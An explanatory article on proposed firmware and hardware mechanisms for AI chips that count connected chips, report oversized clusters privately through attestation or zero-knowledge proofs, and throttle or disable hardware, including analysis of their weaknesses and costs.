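# Privacy-preserving firmware for AI chips that reports oversized clusters or disables hardware

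## The proposal and the technology it relies on

Researchers have proposed firmware for AI chips that would detect when an owner connects more of them than a rule allows, report this without exposing the owner's data, and slow or stop the chips. For example, if a company is allowed to connect 1,000 chips and connects 1,200, the firmware, which is low-level code on the chips, would detect the excess. Depending on the design, it would then either send a regulator a signed message that the limit has been crossed, containing nothing about the company's models or data, or cut the chips off from each other until the company removes the extra 200. As of December 2026, no complete system of this kind is known to exist. Nvidia already sells chips with some of the necessary security features, and members of the US Congress have introduced bills on chip security, but most of the parts exist only as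 designs.

The case involves counting the connected chips, reporting the result and disabling the hardware, and these three functions can be adopted separately. With counting alone, the chips would keep a local log that an inspector opens only after an incident. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares this to the black box on an airplane. Adding a report leaves the response to the law, so the 1,200 chips keep running while the regulator decides what to do. Counting and disabling can also work without a report, in which case the chips stop exchanging data at full speed and nobody outside learns of it. Disabling can also work without counting. Under offline licensing, for example, a chip works only while it holds a signed, limited license, regardless of which other chips it is connected to.

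*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, similarly distinguishes monitoring, verification and enforcement. These functions also need different levels of protection. Petrie and Aarne think verification needs only a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows afterward that somebody opened it. A guarantee about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which reacts at once, for example by erasing keys or destroying the chip. Otherwise, an owner who no longer minds being caught could remove the part that enforces the rule.

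### Chips, clusters and firmware

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for AI computation, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) are the most common kind. High-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A rule that applied only to these chips would not affect phones, cars or most computers.

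A cluster is a set of AI chips connected so that they can work on one computation. The links that carry data between them are called the interconnect, and their speeds differ greatly. Nvidia's H100, the chip many published designs use for their figures, can exchange about 900 gigabytes per second with nearby chips over a link called NVLink. Petrie and Aarne give a figure of 128 gigabytes per second for PCIe, the connection that leads toward the wider data-center network.

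Large training runs have needed many chips because one chip has too little memory and would take too long. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, in a long series of small steps. A large model and its working data do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide them among several chips, which have to pass intermediate results to each other within every step. Training also takes a great many operations. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip could plausibly sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, and at that rate it would take almost 8,000 years to perform that many. A thousand such chips would take about eight years, and 100,000 about a month. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer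 used by 2025.

The chips also have to be closely connected, because groups of chips that train on different portions of the data must keep combining their results. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of corrections takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Moving it takes about a fifth of a second at NVLink speed, 1.6 seconds at PCIe speed and nearly half an hour over a one-gigabit internet line, and a training run may repeat the exchange many thousands of times. Real systems split and compress this traffic, but the differences in speed are large enough to explain why regulators might care how chips are connected as well as who owns them. A company with 100,000 chips in a hundred separate groups can run many small jobs, but until recently it could not easily have trained one very large model on them. O'Gara and colleagues expect better methods of decentralized training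 to make slow links less of an obstacle.

Firmware is the code that runs on a device to control its basic functions, beneath the user's software. It appeals to the designers of these rules because a chip's owner can alter or replace ordinary software, whereas many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has approved. Firmware is also quicker to deploy than new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with purpose-built rule-checking circuits would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. A firmware update could reach chips that are already installed, but it would depend on the manufacturer's cooperation and on whatever physical security those chips already have.

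### The security features

Most of these designs rely on digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since, but cannot use that key to forge a new one.

Secure boot applies such a check at start-up. The chip's first instructions, which the owner cannot rewrite, check the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and run the firmware only if the signature is valid. Owners can often switch this check off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that an update could probably remove that option.

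Secure boot alone would still accept an old version of the firmware, since the manufacturer signed that one too. If version 7 introduced the limit of 1,000 chips, an owner could remove the limit by reinstalling version 6. Rollback protection prevents this with a one-way counter in secure memory. The chip compares the firmware's version number with the counter and rejects anything older.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and firmware, which lets someone elsewhere check what a chip is running. Typically, the party doing the checking sends the chip a nonce, a number used once, so that the chip's owner cannot replay an old answer. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, combines it with the nonce and any other facts to be reported, and signs the result with a private key that never leaves the hardware. The receiver checks the signature and compares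 the fingerprint with that of the approved version. Internet standards distinguish the roles of attester, verifier and relying party, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) sets out. In the case of the 1,200 chips, each chip would be an attester, the verifier might be a service run by the manufacturer, and the relying party would be the regulator who acts on the result.

A commitment fixes hidden data now so that nobody can change it later. To commit to a count *n*, the chip picks a long random number *r* and publishes *c* = *H*(*n*, *r*), where *H* is a hash function. A hash function turns any input into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly run it backward. An inspector who later receives *n* and *r* can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches *c*. The commitment is binding because finding a different count that gives the same *c* is infeasible. It is also hiding,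 because without *r* anyone could hash every count from 1 to 100,000 in a moment and see which one matches.

A zero-knowledge proof goes a step further and makes it possible to check a statement about hidden data without ever opening it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. A standard illustration has a prover with a red ball and a green ball, identical apart from color, and a color-blind verifier who doubts that they differ. The verifier puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. They repeat this many times. The procedure has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

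- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the procedure, the verifier accepts it. A prover who can see the colors always answers correctly.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover can succeed only with a very small probability. With two identical balls the prover has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.
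- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. He knew before each answer whether he had swapped the balls, so he could have written out the whole exchange by himself, and he still has no idea which ball is red. The formal definition generalizes this. An efficient program without access to the secret must be able to produce transcripts that the verifier cannot tell from real ones.

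For a cluster limit, the chips or their owner would publish a commitment to the count *n* and then prove that *n* is at most 1,000. The regulator would not learn whether *n* was 40 or 990.

### Two meanings of "zero-knowledge"

Writers on AI chips use "zero-knowledge proof" both for the mathematical proof and, more loosely, for any arrangement in which a trusted device examines private data and discloses only a verdict. Petrie and Aarne use it loosely when they apply the phrase "hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof" to automated checks that spare developers from showing model details to auditors. Such a device may well reveal as little as a mathematical proof would, but the grounds for trusting it are different. The soundness of a mathematical proof rests on probability and usually on the difficulty of some computing problem, whereas a device's verdict is only as reliable as its firmware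 and physical protection. An attacker who extracts the signing key from a chip can use it to certify that 900 chips are connected while 1,200 are running.

Many designs need attestation from trusted hardware even if they also use a zero-knowledge proof in the strict, mathematical sense. Such a proof can show that a committed number is below 1,000, but not where the number came from. If the owner chose it, the proof is worthless to the regulator. Something therefore has to tie the number to the actual machines. In these proposals, that is usually a chip that counts neighboring chips and signs the result.

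### Origins of the idea

The first detailed proposal dealt with training runs, and only in passing with the size of clusters. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested firmware that occasionally stores a hash of the model weights in a chip's memory, as a commitment to those weights. An inspector could later demand weights that match the hash and an account of the training that produced them. A footnote raises the possibility of restricting how chips connect.

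Export controls then shifted the focus from inspection to enforcement. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the US Commerce Department asked in October 2023 for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large models and indicated that chips with such features might be exempt from its restrictions. Two reports followed in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) introduced the term "on-chip governance" and sketched a hardened security module that would block a chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current license. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND proposed the fixed set, a group of chips allowed fast communication only with each other. That April, James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*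 (2024) argued that a firmware update could add offline licensing to existing chips, perhaps within a year, if they had the right security features.

Each of these schemes was designed for a particular rule or use. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from the summer of 2024, proposed a "cryptographically certified firmware layer" that could check any rules several parties had jointly approved. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original concept. In the fuller design, a small, auditable guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure monitors the AI chip and enforces the rules. The memo's backers expected to show compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

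The closest predecessor of the 1,000-chip rule is in the same project's interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024). The report describes chips that by default communicate with each other only slowly. Before forming a cluster, the chips establish which of them belong to it and check that its total computing speed is below a threshold. The limit was meant partly to protect owners. Small clusters would be exempt from every other rule, and an owner who objected to a later, more intrusive rule could permanently return to this one.

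Later proposals made the limit adjustable or added a way to shut down the hardware. CNAS's second paper, in December 2024, described a cap on fast connections that the exporter could change after the sale. O'Gara and colleagues described a cap that only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, could change. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed an off-switch made of thousands of independent circuits on each chip, so that an attacker could not disable it at a single point. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposed automatically shutting down clusters above a threshold as part of a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on dangerous training.

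By 2026 some proposals combined private reporting with automatic throttling, including one for signed compute leases. Under that scheme, the factory gives every chip a unique key, which the chip regularly uses to sign a statement of its identity, firmware and connections. A job above a set size, for instance 10²⁶ operations, can run across many chips only with a lease signed by an authorized auditor or a national AI safety institute. If the hardware detects an unauthorized cluster, the interconnect reduces the bandwidth between the chips. To report total computation and network layout without revealing weights or training data, developers generate zero-knowledge proofs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor sealed off from the rest of the machine. The proposal is more an outline than an engineering design, and does not specify exactly what the proofs would have to establish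 or how a chip would recognize a forbidden layout.

*Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes a related scheme for AI agents. It pairs attestation with licenses that a chip can check offline, so the chip never needs to reach the issuer to operate. Each license must state its budget in a unit that hardware can meter, such as operations or running time, because a chip cannot attest to a quantity it does not measure. A limit on connected chips must likewise be stated in terms the hardware can measure.

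## How chips could detect that too many are connected

A limit of 1,000 connected chips is hard to check from inside any one chip, because each piece of hardware in a cluster has information only about its immediate surroundings. Suppose a company installs 1,200 chips in 150 servers of eight. Each chip exchanges data over NVLink with the seven others in its server. All other data reaches it through a network card, which connects to a switch, which connects to more switches. The chip would receive the same information about its surroundings if the company owned 80 chips or 80,000. O'Gara and colleagues point out that network cards and switches also receive information only about directly attached devices. A server's main processor can list its own network ports but may have no information about how the rest of the cluster is laid out.

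Management software can monitor the whole cluster. Nvidia's programs include NCCL, which coordinates data exchange among the chips in a job, UFM, which manages the network, and DCGM, which monitors the GPUs. Reading the chip count from such a program would be the easiest solution if the owner cooperated, but the owner runs these programs and can alter them. A modified copy could report 1,000 chips while 1,200 are running. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could require such software without leaving easy ways to evade the requirement. Data centers also differ in layout and mix equipment from several suppliers, each with its own management tools.

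The problem is smaller when a company rents the chips it uses. Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and how they are networked, mainly for billing and fraud detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of monitoring as deployable today, but one provider's records do not cover chips that a customer rents elsewhere or runs in its own building.

For companies that own their chips, most proposals move the check into firmware or hardware that the owner cannot rewrite. Current chips already have processors that could run it. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which run a unit with access to everything on the chip. New firmware could make such a unit check the chip's connections, but the unit would still need a way to detect connections it cannot see from its own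 chip.

### The fixed set

With a fixed set, chips don't need to count how many others they are connected to. Somebody decides in advance which chips belong together, and each chip only has to check whether the device at the other end of a link is on its list.

A regulator would first limit how many chips can form a pod, a group built to work as a unit. The limit might be 1,000 chips. Whoever assembles a pod would then register the identity of each chip in it. Before sending data at full speed, a chip would use its root of trust, a protected circuit that holds its identity and keys, to check that the recipient belongs to the same pod. It would limit its traffic with all other devices to a low speed. In O'Gara and colleagues' version, the chips also test for altered firmware and for extra chips connected to the pod, and stop working if they find either.

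Each chip can enforce the speed limit by measuring its own traffic. The H100 already has counters for data sent over NVLink and PCIe, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, but Nvidia built them for debugging and they have little protection against tampering.

One proposal, which came out of a US Commerce Department request for comment, would keep traffic outside the pod below 1 gigabyte per second. This might work because it would greatly slow training across pods. For a model with 70 billion weights, the gradients, which are the corrections that the chips combine after each training step, take up 140 gigabytes. Sending them once takes 0.16 seconds over NVLink and 140 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second. If the computation in each step takes 10 seconds, two pods that wait for a full exchange every time need 150 seconds per step, so training is about 15 times slower.

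Serving a finished model to users needs far less bandwidth than training it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that the packaging around each streamed token (a word or piece of a word) takes about 200 bytes. At that size, a link of 1 gigabyte per second could carry roughly 5 million tokens per second, so a pod behind a slow link could still run a busy chatbot.

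*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while permitting other legitimate high-performance computing. The 140-second figure assumes a full exchange at every step, but training methods designed for slow links avoid this. For this reason, Al Ramiah and colleagues expect only modest near-term benefits from fixed sets, and would use them only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation.

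Broken chips are another difficulty, because chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to replace them regularly. A pod of 1,000 with permanent membership would shrink with every failure, but if replacements can be added, an owner could report healthy chips as broken, receive new ones and end up with more than 1,000. A safe procedure would have to remove the old chip from every other member's list as it adds the new one. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question.

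An attacker could also connect separate pods through a few compromised chips. Suppose the company divides its 1,200 chips into two pods of 600. Each pod first averages its own gradients, and the result is no larger than the gradients from a single copy of the model. One compromised chip in each pod could then pass the averages to the other pod at high speed. The attacker would have to tamper with two chips instead of 1,200, so even an expensive method might be worthwhile.

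If the rule covers only direct links such as NVLink, the owner could still send data to other chips over PCIe, through the server's main processor. This would slow training, and designers could discourage it further by adding a delay to PCIe connections.

### The adjustable cap

The regulator or other authority in charge of an adjustable cap can change it without anyone rebuilding the pods. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, and two chips check each other's identities before they exchange data. Each chip also counts the chips it exchanges data with and refuses new ones once it reaches the cap. The chips periodically check the cap, and if the authority has lowered it, they restrict or shut down communication with other chips.

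This makes repairs easier than under a fixed set, because a replacement chip proves its identity like any other and takes the place of the failed one. If the company's allowance rises from 1,000 chips to 2,000, the authority only has to send a new instruction. However, an attacker who can forge that instruction can raise the cap on every chip at once. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether such remote changes can be made secure enough to stop even a moderately resourced attacker.

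A deeper problem is that the proposed cap may not limit the size of the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues first describe a cap on the total number of interconnected chips, but their technical description limits how many others each chip may communicate with. In one common method of combining gradients, the chips form a ring, and each passes partial sums to the next until all of them have the total. Every chip has only two partners however large the ring is, so a cap of 999 partners per chip would allow 1,200 chips, or 100,000, to train together. To limit the size of the cluster, the firmware would have to account for each chip's partners, their partners, and so on, which again requires a view of the whole cluster.

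### The interlock

The flexHEG design of Petrie and Aarne tracks which chips can work together by controlling encryption keys. Its guarantee processor works through an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the AI chip. The interlock encrypts whatever leaves the sealed enclosure, and only a device with the right key can read it. Two chips joined by a cable still can't read each other's data without the key, so a record of which devices hold which keys also shows which devices can work together.

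The interlock can treat the AI chip as a black box. It does not rely on the chip to report its own activity accurately, and its designers need to know less about the chip's internal workings, which may be trade secrets.

Petrie and Aarne consider placing the detection mechanism on the AI chip, on a small separate chip beside it, inside the memory, or in a separate network component. The closer the mechanism is to the processor, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, more than three times as much as over NVLink and more than 20 times as much as over PCIe.

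The network card is the most promising place to add an interlock to existing machines. Operators can replace the card without replacing the AI chip, and cards such as Nvidia's ConnectX-8 can already encrypt traffic and run programs while handling up to 100 gigabytes per second. Amazon uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers. But large cloud companies have built their own systems for configuring and encrypting their networks, and these would be expensive to replace.

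An interlock on the network card also misses NVLink traffic, which never passes through the card. Nvidia's NVL72 system uses NVLink to connect 72 GPUs in a rack. A count based on network cards would need reliable information about how many chips are behind each card.

### Encrypted cluster formation

Before a job starts, the guarantee processors set up the cluster in seven steps:

1. The owner declares a graph, a list of all the devices in the planned cluster that shows which may send data to which. Each device has a unique ID.
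2. The guarantee processor at each device reads the graph and lists the devices to which it will have to send data.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices. In the logging and approval version, it asks an outside governance system for permission to send to them, and the system returns an approval certificate along with the keys. In the decentralized version, it looks up the keys in a local table.
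4. It generates a random session key, a temporary key for this job, and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key with their private keys. They can also check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the approved session keys into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

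The chips cannot read each other's data until they complete step 7. In the logging and approval version, the governance system therefore has a record of the planned cluster before any work begins.

If the company declares a graph of 1,200 chips, the system receives 1,200 requests at step 3, each naming a sender and its recipients. To count the chips in a cluster, the system can group any two that are connected directly or through other chips. This also works for a ring, where each request names only one recipient but the requests together link all 1,200 chips. Since the limit is 1,000, the system can log the excess or withhold the certificates to keep the chips from reaching step 5.

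The company might instead declare one cluster of 1,000 chips and another of 200. Both comply with the limit, and neither holds kels for the other. If the company later asks to connect one chip in the small cluster to one in the large cluster, the request looks harmless by itself. To detect that it would link 1,200 chips, the system has to consider the new connection together with those already in force.

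To count connected chips, the governance system must track which older connections still work. Suppose the company runs one group of 1,000 chips on Monday and a partly different group on Tuesday. If Monday's keys never expire, the system cannot distinguish two separate jobs from one oversized cluster. The protocol lets the approving system set time limits on keys, and an accurate count would depend on those limits.

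The decentralized version sends no record to anyone outside. Each guarantee processor still reads the declared graph, so it could count the devices and refuse to continue above 1,000. However, the owner could give different graphs to different chips. For example, the owner could split the 1,200 chips into two halves and give each half a graph of its own 600 chips plus one from the other half. Every chip would count 601, although all 1,200 are linked through the two chips that appear in both graphs. The chips could prevent this by comparing hashes of their graphs before they share session keys, but the seven steps do not include this comparison.

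### Weak points in the protocol

If all 1,200 chips communicate directly with one another, each has to encrypt its session key 1,199 times during the key exchange, for a total of about 1.4 million encryptions. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 10 billion. Petrie and Aarne note that routing approval through a central service would reduce this work.

Each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. Anyone who breaks into a recipient can therefore read the sender's traffic or forge messages from the sender. A compromised chip could also pass its keys to chips outside the declared graph, letting them join without being counted. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of their earlier transmissions with their private keys. The signatures would expose forged messages, but they would not reveal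 an extra chip that only receives data.

Some network switches use a technology called SHARP to add up gradients as the data passes through. They cannot do this with encrypted data unless they hold the keys, so they would have to become flexHEG devices themselves and appear in the graph. The governance system would then need to distinguish their IDs from those of AI chips, or it would count too many chips.

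### The cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption for AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and also detects changes to it. The AES part runs 14 rounds of about four operations each, or roughly 50 operations per byte. The check for changes adds about half as much, for a total of about 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the share of its computing power that encryption would use is

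share = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Traffic encrypted | Speed | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |

The paper's own calculation for PCIe mistakenly prints the memory speed of 3,000 gigabytes per second, but its result of 0.5% matches 128.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. Counting connected chips requires encrypting only the links between them, so the 11% for memory would not normally apply. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical scenarios and 5% to satisfy a regulation. Encrypting NVLink traffic on the chip's main processors would add about 3%, which would be too expensive for most voluntary uses but might be acceptable if the law required it.

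Dedicated circuits could encrypt data sent between chips with less overhead and almost no delay. AES-GCM generates a stream of random-looking bits from the key and combines it with the data in one simple operation, so a circuit can prepare the stream before the data arrives. The H100 has such circuits for PCIe, although Nvidia's implementation adds some delay. O'Gara and colleagues think NVLink would probably need them too before customers could run confidential jobs across several GPUs. If so, manufacturers have a commercial reason to install the hardware that a cluster limit would need. Without that hardware, chips could challenge each other to prove their identities at random moments, which adds less overhead but is less secure.

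### Limits and monitoring outside the chips

If inspectors can enter a data center, the chips may not need to count how many are connected. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using external network equipment to limit the connections instead. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other and a slow link to everything else that can carry a chatbot's text but not gradients. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring, and inspectors would not have to see any code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly rates external limits on cluster size as near-term and limits built into chips as speculative. Firmware is mainly attractive where inspections are impractical or unwelcome.

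Inspectors could also install taps, devices that copy or record the traffic on a cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes tapping the links between individual chips as very difficult. It suggests tapping network cards, switches or the cables between servers instead, and logging random samples of the data.

Cankaya and colleagues place their device at the edge of the data center. It hashes all the data that enters or leaves, and an auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. The auditor does not have to check every record, because if 0.1% of them are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Passive optical splitters copy the light in a fiber so that each side can check the other's equipment, which removes the need for a processor that both sides trust. The device also rewrites parts of each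 message and adjusts its timing to stop the owner from smuggling out hidden information.

This device could help enforce a cluster limit by monitoring a building's outside connections. If inspectors have counted 1,000 chips in the building and all outside connections pass through the device, chips elsewhere cannot join the cluster without leaving a trace in the hashed traffic. But the device does not observe links inside the building. If the building holds 1,200 chips in two supposedly separate groups, the device cannot detect a cable between them. The design also depends on physical monitoring of the site to rule out other connections, and it does not address chips that the owner never declared.

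### Measuring activity without trusted firmware

All these methods rely on firmware, hardware or equipment that the owner cannot alter. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (February 2026) examined what an outsider could learn about a GPU without relying on such components. They argue that even the H100 has no trustworthy record of its use, because anyone who controls the server can reset or forge its counters. They instead send the GPU a puzzle and time the answer, which comes late if the GPU is busy with other work.

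They tested four kinds of measurement:

- Proof of work. The GPU tries one input after another until it finds one whose hash falls below a target. The hash function, Argon2, needs a lot of memory, which makes it hard to hand the puzzle to another type of processor.
- Verifiable delay function. The GPU squares a number *T* times in a row to compute *g* raised to the power 2ᵀ, modulo a large number *N*. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors cannot speed up the chain.
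- Matrix multiplication. The GPU multiplies large matrices of random-looking numbers. This occupies its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the work in AI.
- Memory residency. The challenger fills much of the GPU's fast memory with random data. At unpredictable times it asks for a hash that depends on the data. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, it has to come back over PCIe, and the answer is late.

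The challenger needs to check the answers with little computation. For matrix multiplication, the researchers used Freivalds' algorithm. To check whether *C* = *AB*, the challenger picks a random vector *r* in each round and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. A wrong answer passes each round with a probability of at most 1 in 2, so it passes five rounds with a probability of at most 1 in 32. With matrices of 32,768 rows and columns, as in the experiments, five rounds take about 2,000 times fewer multiplications than computing the product.

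The researchers ran the puzzles on two Nvidia GPUs, the small T4 and the H100, while language models of different sizes ran on the same chip. On the T4, a model using about 9 gigabytes of memory delayed the proof-of-work answers more than a model using about 2 gigabytes did. The delay function's times varied much less, and it also slowed down when a model competed for the same circuits. On the H100, larger models caused longer delays in the matrix puzzle.

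The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100, answers from the server's memory took over 350 milliseconds longer than answers from the chip's own memory, so the two were easy to tell apart. Loading a model with 72 billion weights pushed some of the random data out of the chip's memory and delayed the answers.

Proof of work shows why a single measurement may say little. Its solving times follow an exponential distribution, in which the typical variation is as large as the average. The challenger therefore adds up the times of *n* puzzles and accepts the total *S* if

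*S* ≤ χ² / (2λ) + *nt*

Here λ is the lowest acceptable number of solutions per second, *t* is the network delay per puzzle, and χ² is a value from a standard statistical table that depends on *n* and the accepted false-alarm rate. With 20 puzzles and a 5% false-alarm rate, and ignoring network delay, the limit is 27.9 times the average solving time at the lowest acceptable speed, while the expected total at that speed is 20 times that average. A GPU working at 72% of the required speed would therefore pass about half the time.

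In 10-minute trials, the three continuous puzzles increased power use and noticeably slowed the language models. The memory test had almost no effect on power use or speed, but it took up 60 gigabytes, three-quarters of the memory on a standard 80-gigabyte H100. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would wrongly flag or clear an owner, and they left setting exact thresholds for each type of hardware to future work.

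These tests measure how busy one GPU is. They could help with a cluster limit if the company claimed that 200 of its 1,200 chips were idle, because a regulator could fill the memory of those 200 with random data and challenge them. But the tests cannot show whether the other 1,000 are working on one job or on ten, and they cannot find chips that the company never declared. Small differences in rounding can distinguish an H100 from another model of GPU, but not from another H100. Monfared and colleagues accept this limitation for their purposes, but if a regulator were counting chips, an undeclared H100 could respond to the challenge in place of one that is supposed to be idle.

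## How a crossed threshold could be reported without exposing user data

Suppose the firmware correctly counts 1,200 chips where the rule allows 1,000. The regulator needs to know that the company is over the limit, but it does not need the model's weights, training data or code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. It may not even need the exact number of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats facts about how many chips a company owns as less sensitive than facts about how it uses them. The size of a cluster falls somewhere in between, because a rival that saw a company go from 300 connected chips to 950 in a week could guess that a large training run had begun.

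### A signed count, a signed verdict and a proof

In the simplest report, a processor in the cluster signs a message containing the cluster's exact size, a fingerprint of the processor's firmware and the regulator's nonce. This is ordinary remote attestation, which *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists among the existing ways for hardware to support claims about AI systems. The regulator learns the cluster's size from every report, so the owner has to trust the regulator to keep it confidential.

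A secure processor could instead compare the count with the limit and sign only the result, "within the limit" or "over the limit". Petrie and Aarne's "hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof" is a signed result of this kind. The regulator then has to trust both the count and the program that compares it with the limit.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a way that many chips could report a joint result. Each guarantee processor issues a signed "receipt" for its chip's work, and the processors merge these into receipts that contain less detail. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a model, a merged receipt gives only the total, X + Y + Z, and a further receipt confirms only that the total is below a limit L. Processors could merge receipts for connections in the same way, replacing a list of 1,200 chips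 with a statement that there are more than 1,000.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses using trusted execution environments in a similar way, to attest that total training computation stayed below a threshold. It identifies Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant existing product because the protected environment is on the AI chip itself, but concludes that this use still requires research and development.

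A signed message can also leak data through its signature. Many signatures include random-looking bits, and malicious firmware could use them to smuggle out fragments of a model. The owner therefore has to trust the firmware too, whether the message contains a count or a verdict.

With a zero-knowledge proof in the strict sense, the chips sign facts about themselves, the owner's computer turns the signatures into a proof, and the regulator checks it. The signatures stay inside the data center, so no information can leave in them. Anyone can check such a proof (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*), but the facts in it still come from the manufacturer's chips.

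| Report | What the regulator learns | What the regulator has to trust | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed count | The exact number of chips | The chips' measurements and keys | The regulator's discretion, and firmware that adds nothing to the message |
| Signed verdict | Whether the cluster is over the limit | The measurements, the keys and the program that compares | Firmware that adds nothing to the message |
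| Zero-knowledge proof | That the cluster is within the limit | The measurements, the keys and the proof system | Its own proving software |

Signatures are a more mature technology than zero-knowledge proofs. Signatures have official standards, whereas *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) found no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs. Some proof systems also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers. A company that kept those secrets could forge proofs, so a regulator would do better with a "transparent" system, which needs no such setup.

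### What the proof would have to establish

No published protocol appears to prove the size of an AI cluster in zero knowledge. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the more basic task of attesting which chips belong to the same cluster. The construction below is therefore an illustration assembled from standard parts.

The manufacturer gives every chip a secret key and enters the matching public key in a registry. The parties use a Merkle tree to avoid handling the whole registry in every proof. They hash the public keys in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until a single value, the root, remains. In a registry of a million chips, 20 hashes are enough to show that a key belongs to the tree, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

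At the start of each reporting period, such as a week, the regulator publishes a label *e* containing the date and a nonce. The chips in a cluster agree on a list of members, and *g* is a commitment to that list. Each chip signs *e* and *g* together. The owner then proves that each of *n* chips holds a registered key, that no chip is counted twice, and that *n* is at most *T*.

The public inputs, which the regulator also has, are the limit *T* = 1,000, the root *R* of the registry, the label *e* and the commitment *g*. The private inputs, which stay with the owner, are the count *n*, the chips' public keys *k*₁, …, *k*ₙ, their signatures, their paths through the tree, and the random number that went into *g*. The proof establishes five conditions:

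1. Each key *k*ᵢ has a valid path to the root *R*.
2. Each key has a matching signature on *e* and *g*.
3. The keys, read as numbers, are in strictly increasing order: *k*₁ < *k*₂ < … < *k*ₙ.
4. The list behind *g* consists of exactly these *n* keys.
5. *n* ≤ *T*.

Condition 3 rules out duplicates cheaply. Comparing every pair among 1,000 keys would take 499,500 comparisons, but a sorted list needs only 999.

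Without condition 4, a company with 1,200 connected chips could submit the signatures of any 1,000 and meet all the other conditions. Condition 4 works only if the firmware refuses to exchange data with chips outside the list and the chips first check that they all have the same list. The seven-step protocol for forming encrypted clusters does not include that check.

Condition 5 looks trivial but needs a trick. These proofs use arithmetic modulo a large prime, where numbers wrap around and "less than" has no direct meaning. The prover therefore writes the difference *T* − *n* with ten binary digits *b*₀, …, *b*₉ and proves two things:

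*b*ⱼ(*b*ⱼ − 1) = 0 for every digit, and *T* − *n* = *b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + … + 512*b*₉

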